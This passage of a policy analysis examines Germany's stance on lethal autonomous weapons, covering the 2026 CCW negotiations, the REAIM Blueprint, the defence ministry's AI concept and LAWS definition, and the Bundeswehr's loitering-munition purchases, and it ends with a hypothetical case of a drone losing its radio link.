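Germany, Belgium, France and Singapore had circulated a paper setting out the options. According to delegates who discussed it, these ranged from renewing the old mandate to using Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties (65 of 128) can call a conference to consider a new protocol. By August 2026, 66 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, according to the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026), but they would not necessarily be ready to force a conference on Russia and the United States.

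Germany's position hardened on 22 October, when it was one of 50 states, including Ireland, Italy, Brazil, Mexico and France, that called for a strict negotiating mandate. The United Kingdom did not join them. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) gives this account, based on a Guardian report.

Two proposed timetables were circulating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, suggested 30 days spread over two years and a draft by 2028.

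### The conference of 16–20 November 2026

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, which stopped all formal talks. It wanted the conference to limit the right of the European Union and other observers to speak, a demand that had no chance of success. The delegations negotiated behind closed doors instead.

Most of the states wanted a legally binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour at the midpoint of the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and the news agency dpa also put the number at nearly 100 (*Regeln für Killerroboter*, Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026). But the United States opposed a concrete mandate for a treaty, and Israel, Belarus and the United Kingdom also had reservations about committing to one. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "some people are hiding behind Russia".

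The majority then gave way step by step. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft mandate changed:

| Time | Task for the experts | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
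| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

The word "protocol" was removed overnight, which also removed the commitment to a binding result. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that lobbies for a treaty, but the agency reports match his account of the outcome.

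The conference ended on 21 November. Government experts have until 2028 to work on an instrument and must also recommend whether it should lead to a binding treaty.

According to dpa, the German government called before the conference for a binding treaty that would ban systems completely beyond human control and set conditions for other systems with autonomous functions. During the conference, its delegation made clear that it would accept less to avoid blocking consensus, though dpa does not quote the delegation or specify which concessions it offered. Germany had already shown its willingness to compromise in September, when it praised the shortened GGE report on the grounds that "consensus is built on concessions".

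### Is the consensus forum worth keeping?

Thomas Küchenmeister, who speaks for Stop Killer Robots in Germany, called the new mandate spineless and said it did nothing to slow the arms race. He also warned that human control means little if soldiers have only seconds to check whether a machine's proposal is lawful. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation concerned with AI risks, complained that states had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year while the weapons were already in use. Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere.

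Others saw some progress. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's top disarmament official, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was either half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the parties had agreed to start drafting an instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). That is a step beyond the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument, but the new mandate leaves the legal form just as open.

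The case for staying in the CCW depends on which states take part. Singapore, one of Germany's partners on the options paper, argued in September that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states building these weapons. South Africa, like Austria, wanted a negotiating mandate, but it warned against moving the talks elsewhere because it feared this would deepen divisions.

The history of landmines supports both sides. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, willing states negotiated the Ottawa Convention of 1997 outside it. More than 160 countries joined, including Germany, but Russia, China and the United States never did. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland moved to leave the convention because of the threat from Russia. Such a treaty can be negotiated quickly and attract many members, but they may leave when threatened by a neighbour that never joined.

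That argument is strongest if Russia and the United States might eventually accept binding rules in the CCW. In September, Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. The United States asked for a mandate of several years and for voluntary exchanges of national practice. Either country can still stop the experts' draft from becoming a protocol in 2028.

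## Does the endorsement fit Germany's position in Geneva?

The endorsement is compatible with Germany's aims in Geneva, mainly because the Blueprint requires too little to obstruct a treaty. It is less clear how much the endorsement and the Geneva position together restrain Germany. Germany rejects only weapons beyond human control, and in 2026 it began buying AI-supported loitering munitions.

| | The Blueprint | Germany's position in Geneva |
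|---|---|---|
| Scope | All military AI | Weapons with autonomous functions |
| Legal force | Political declaration | Binding treaty, though Germany would accept less |
| Standard | "Appropriate" human involvement | A ban on weapons beyond human control, and rules for others with autonomous functions |
| Membership | 61 endorsers at the summit | 128 CCW parties, each of which can block a decision |

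The Blueprint and the Geneva talks overlap only on autonomous weapons, so Germany cannot contradict itself on other military AI, such as software that proposes targets. The Blueprint's lack of legal force does not create a conflict either, because a government can declare support for a principle now and spend years negotiating a binding version.

The standards are compatible too. The weapons Germany wants to ban are those that nobody controls. They have no human involvement, so they would all fail paragraph 9(e) of the Blueprint. Germany would not ban every weapon that fails that paragraph, however. If an operator has two seconds to approve each strike, the human involvement may well be inadequate, but Germany would regulate such a weapon rather than ban it.

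A state's endorsement of the Blueprint is weak evidence of its position on a treaty. The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the Blueprint but resisted a treaty mandate in November 2026. The evidence that Germany wants a ban therefore has to come from its record in Geneva.

### The case that they fit

Paragraph 19 of the Blueprint names the GGE and treats the various initiatives as complementary. Germany moved towards backing a binding treaty after Seoul, so the endorsement evidently did not soften its position.

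The government has also explained how it reconciles a ban with military use of the technology. The opposition party AfD asked how Germany could argue for bans in Geneva while helping NATO to develop technical standards for the same systems. In its answer of 1 April 2026, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government distinguished three categories:

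- weapons with automated functions
- weapons with autonomous functions under human control
- fully autonomous weapons beyond human control

Germany rejects only fully autonomous weapons and wants an international ban on them. It wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions. Under this approach, the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr) can buy a drone that steers itself to a target without contradicting either the Blueprint or the proposed ban, as long as a human remains in control. The argument depends on where the government draws the line between autonomous functions and full autonomy, and its answer includes no technical test for drawing that line.

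### A substitute for a treaty

Governments that don't want a treaty could cite the Blueprint to argue that states have already dealt with the problem. Germany's first proposal in Geneva, in 2017, was a political declaration. In September 2026 the United States asked for voluntary exchanges of national practice, which is close to what paragraph 11 of the Blueprint encourages.

But resistance to a treaty predates REAIM. In *Internationale Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme*, a list of questions to the government from August 2022, the Left Party members of parliament Al-Dailami, Hunko and Nastić blamed vetoes by the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and others for the failure of a ban in late 2021. Dahlmann (2023), writing in May of that year for the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, saw promising proposals in Geneva and clear convergence on how to turn human control into rules, but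 no consensus.

The United States also did not endorse the 2026 REAIM text and continued to oppose a treaty mandate. If it had wanted REAIM as a substitute for a treaty, it would have had good reason to endorse that text. There is a real risk that the Blueprint could delay a treaty, but little sign so far that it has.

### No minimum of control

Because the Blueprint sets no minimum level of human involvement, Germany could endorse it and still allow its forces to use weapons with hardly any supervision. The Geneva draft has the same problem because it also relies on the word "appropriate", although it adds limits on targets, time and area.

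Germany has a more detailed standard of its own. The defence ministry (BMVg) published it in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the public version of its AI concept, which took effect on 9 April 2026. Germany and France consider human control of weapons with autonomous functions sufficient if, among other things, people:

- have suitable training and understand how the weapon works and reacts to its surroundings
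- can evaluate and monitor its reliability
- can set its rules of engagement
- define the mission precisely, including its aim, types of target, duration and area
- take responsibility for using the weapon and for any violations of international humanitarian law
- use it only within a responsible chain of command

The conditions do set a minimum, since a weapon with no limit on where or how long it may search for targets would not meet them. But none of them requires a person to approve each individual target. The BMVg explicitly distinguishes human control from human interaction. People are to take part in selecting and attacking targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires it. The ministry thinks less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

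This wording has a sound military reason, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile and few people would want a human to approve every shot. But it could also cover an attack on land if the ministry judged that the context allowed it.

Germany has a minimum, but it comes from a national document, so the ministry could lower it without clearly departing from the Blueprint.

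### A ban on weapons nobody wants

The most serious objection is about Germany's definition of a fully autonomous weapon. The BMVg agreed a definition of LAWS with the Foreign Office and gives it in a footnote to the AI concept. To meet it, a weapon must be intended primarily to use lethal force against people alone. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control.

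The conditions exclude a drone built to hunt tanks, because its targets are objects, and a weapon whose software stops learning when it leaves the factory. They also exclude any weapon for which an officer chooses the area and time of the attack, because that choice is human influence. This leaves only machines that no commander could direct, which few armed forces would want.

Other definitions are much wider. The Red Cross description, as cited in the peace group DFG-VK's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2024), covers systems that act on their own after a human has activated them, so a weapon can qualify even if a human launches it. The Geneva rolling text also includes systems used only against objects. A drone that selects tanks by itself would therefore be a LAWS under the draft that Germany accepted as a basis for negotiations, but not under the definition its own ministries use.

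German critics raised the problem well before the AI concept appeared. Al-Dailami, Hunko and Nastić pointed out in 2022 that the 2021 coalition agreement had added two words to the earlier promise to reject autonomous weapons, which now covered only "lethal" weapons "completely" removed from human control. They also asked why Germany was not among the 23 states that called in March 2022 for a ban on autonomous weapons too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal requirements.

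Two years later, Al-Dailami, Nastić and other members of the new party BSW went further in *Zur internationalen Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme*. They called the question of when a weapon is outside any framework of human control philosophical rather than technical. They asked whether a weapon would count as a LAWS if people could only start it and abort it with a "kill switch". Under the ministry's 2026 definition it almost certainly would not, because the switch is a form of human control.

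The government applied its categories to a real weapon in January 2025. Germany was financing 4,000 drones for Ukraine, made by the German company Helsing with a Ukrainian partner. Citing a newspaper report, AfD members described a drone that compares what it detects with stored data on tanks, vehicles and guns, then dives at a match without a further order. The government replied in *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (Bundesregierung, 2025) that it did not consider the drones fully autonomous.

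The government declined to say whether the weapons could choose between several targets or whether anyone could abort an attack, arguing that such details would expose Ukrainian capabilities. That is a good reason for secrecy in wartime, but it left parliament unable to check the weapons' classification, which depends most on those details.

There are two replies to the charge of narrowness. First, a ban can be useful before anyone wants the weapon, as when the CCW parties banned blinding lasers before armies had used them in battle. Second, the BMVg itself warns that adversaries may increasingly hand over decisions and attacks to autonomous or fully autonomous systems.

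The better reply is that the ban is only half of Germany's position. Nearly all existing weapons fall outside the ban, and Germany wants binding rules for those with autonomous functions. This reply is fair, but Germany's position will restrict few existing weapons until states agree on those rules.

### The rules for the armed forces

Germany can also apply the REAIM texts at home without waiting for the talks in Geneva. The AfD asked which points of the A Coruña text the federal government would turn into laws or military regulations. Without naming any point or regulation, the government answered that it had endorsed the text and "includes" its contents in all regulations on related matters.

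The BMVg's AI concept took effect eight days after that answer and overlaps with much of the A Coruña text. Both call for automatic logs that nobody can alter, training at several levels, and a reporting system for serious unintended effects. The BMVg also has a chief AI officer.

These measures may not have come from REAIM. The ministry attributes its principles mainly to NATO and EU rules and mentions REAIM only in a footnote listing initiatives to which Germany has contributed. It had also checked several of the concept's web references in August 2025, half a year before the A Coruña summit, so it probably drafted part of the concept before the summit. The government's claim is plausible as a description of the content, but the documents do not show that the REAIM text changed anything.

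The ministry has gone further on software updates than the parties in Geneva. It requires a new conformity check after any substantial change to an AI system, and renewed validation before an update during a mission. These checks matter as much as the original approval because an update can change what a drone recognises as a target. The ministry also requires a legal review before the Bundeswehr introduces a weapon with AI components.

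The concept's overall aim is to make responsible use possible without substantially restricting or delaying it. Risk management under the concept must also weigh the dangers of not using AI, such as being weaker than an enemy. This agrees with the reassurance in paragraph 12 of the Blueprint.

Part of the concept may not be public. The government told parliament that the concept had 46 pages plus annexes, but the public version has 36 plus annexes. The BMVg describes the public version as "largely" based on the classified one.

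### The drones Germany is buying

The budget committee of the German parliament, the Bundestag, approved the first two contracts for loitering munitions on 25 February 2026 and a third framework agreement on 15 April.

| Maker | Drone | First order | Ceiling | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing | HX-2 | €268 million | €1 billion | Passed live-warhead trials |
| Stark Defence | Virtus | €268 million | €1 billion | Passed live-warhead trials |
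| Rheinmetall | FV-014 | Almost €300 million | Almost €2.4 billion | Qualification still to come |

C4ISRNET's *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) reports the first orders for Helsing and Stark. Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) gives the Budget Committee's ceiling on those contracts. Defensemirror.com's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026) gives the figures for the third agreement and lists the range of the first two drones as up to 100 kilometres. Germany plans to buy tens of thousands of these drones in all, according to the news agency dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026).

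Few of them are on firm order yet. In September, Rhein-Zeitung's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* (2026) reported that deliveries would start soon. But in November the firm orders still covered only munitions for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The Bundestag had allowed the ministry to buy series-produced drones only once they had qualified.

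The reported conditions concern money and technical maturity. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* calls the arrangement "control-by-instalment" because the committee kept a veto over the scale of the purchases. It also reports that the Greens raised concerns about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. None of the reported conditions covers how much of an attack the software may carry out alone.

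The published rules do not settle that question either. Neither the April answer nor the AI concept's passages on human control require an operator to approve each strike. When the AfD asked about drone swarms too large for meaningful human control, the federal government replied that it saw no danger because the Bundeswehr always uses AI within the law and its rules of engagement.

The number of drones could make supervision difficult. According to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026), the Bundeswehr apparently expects at least 25 per cent of the drones to hit their targets in combat. At that minimum rate, soldiers would need an average of four drones per hit. An operator who has to follow several at once has less time to judge each target.

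The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, has argued that promises in successive coalition agreements imply a need for national regulation. The AI concept partly meets that need. A public rule stating who authorizes a strike, and what happens if that person loses contact with the drone, would meet more of it.

### When the radio link fails

Suppose an operator watching a loitering munition's camera feed recognises an enemy tank in an open field and approves the attack. Twenty seconds before impact, jamming cuts the radio link. The onboard software keeps following the tank and hits it. This example is invented and does not describe how the HX-2 or the Virtus works.

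The attack is probably acceptable under the Blueprint. A human chose the target, and under paragraph 9(c) the operator and the chain of command stay responsible for the result. Whether their involvement was "appropriate" is debatable, but many existing guided missiles also need no further human input after someone fires them at a target.

Under Germany's classification, the drone has either an automated function or an autonomous function under human control, so it is not fully autonomous. The government has not explained how it distinguishes these two kinds of function. Losing the link does not change the drone's category, since the ministry does not equate control with constant interaction.

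Under the rolling text, the drone may not be a LAWS if its software can only follow a target that a human has identified. But the GGE chair reads the text as covering what a system can do, so the drone could count as a LAWS if it can also find and select a target by itself, even though it did not use that ability here.

In a variant of this case, the tank drives behind a barn after the link fails, and the software loses track of it. The drone searches the area, finds another vehicle that it classifies as a tank, and attacks. No human has seen this second vehicle, which might be a tank or a large tractor.

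- **The Blueprint:** Paragraph 9(d) calls for safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences, which is an argument for making the drone break off when it loses its target. But the text does not require this, and a government could still call the operator's earlier involvement appropriate.
- **The German categories:** The drone is still not fully autonomous, because a human launched it and set its mission. Whether it remained under human control depends on what the operator approved. If the order covered any tank in that area for the next hour, the attack could meet the ministry's conditions. If it covered only the first tank, the software went beyond its instructions.
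- **The rolling text:** The drone selected and attacked a target without further human intervention, so it is a LAWS. With farm vehicles nearby, the attack is probably illegal, because the operator could not foresee its effects. The December 2025 version also says that somebody should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and without a radio link the operator cannot.

The rolling text is the strictest of the three, but its clause on deactivation uses only "should", and the draft binds no state. The BMVg requires planners to prepare for network failures and to develop and practise alternative procedures, but it does not specify whether a drone that has lost contact with its operator and lost its target should keep searching or break off.
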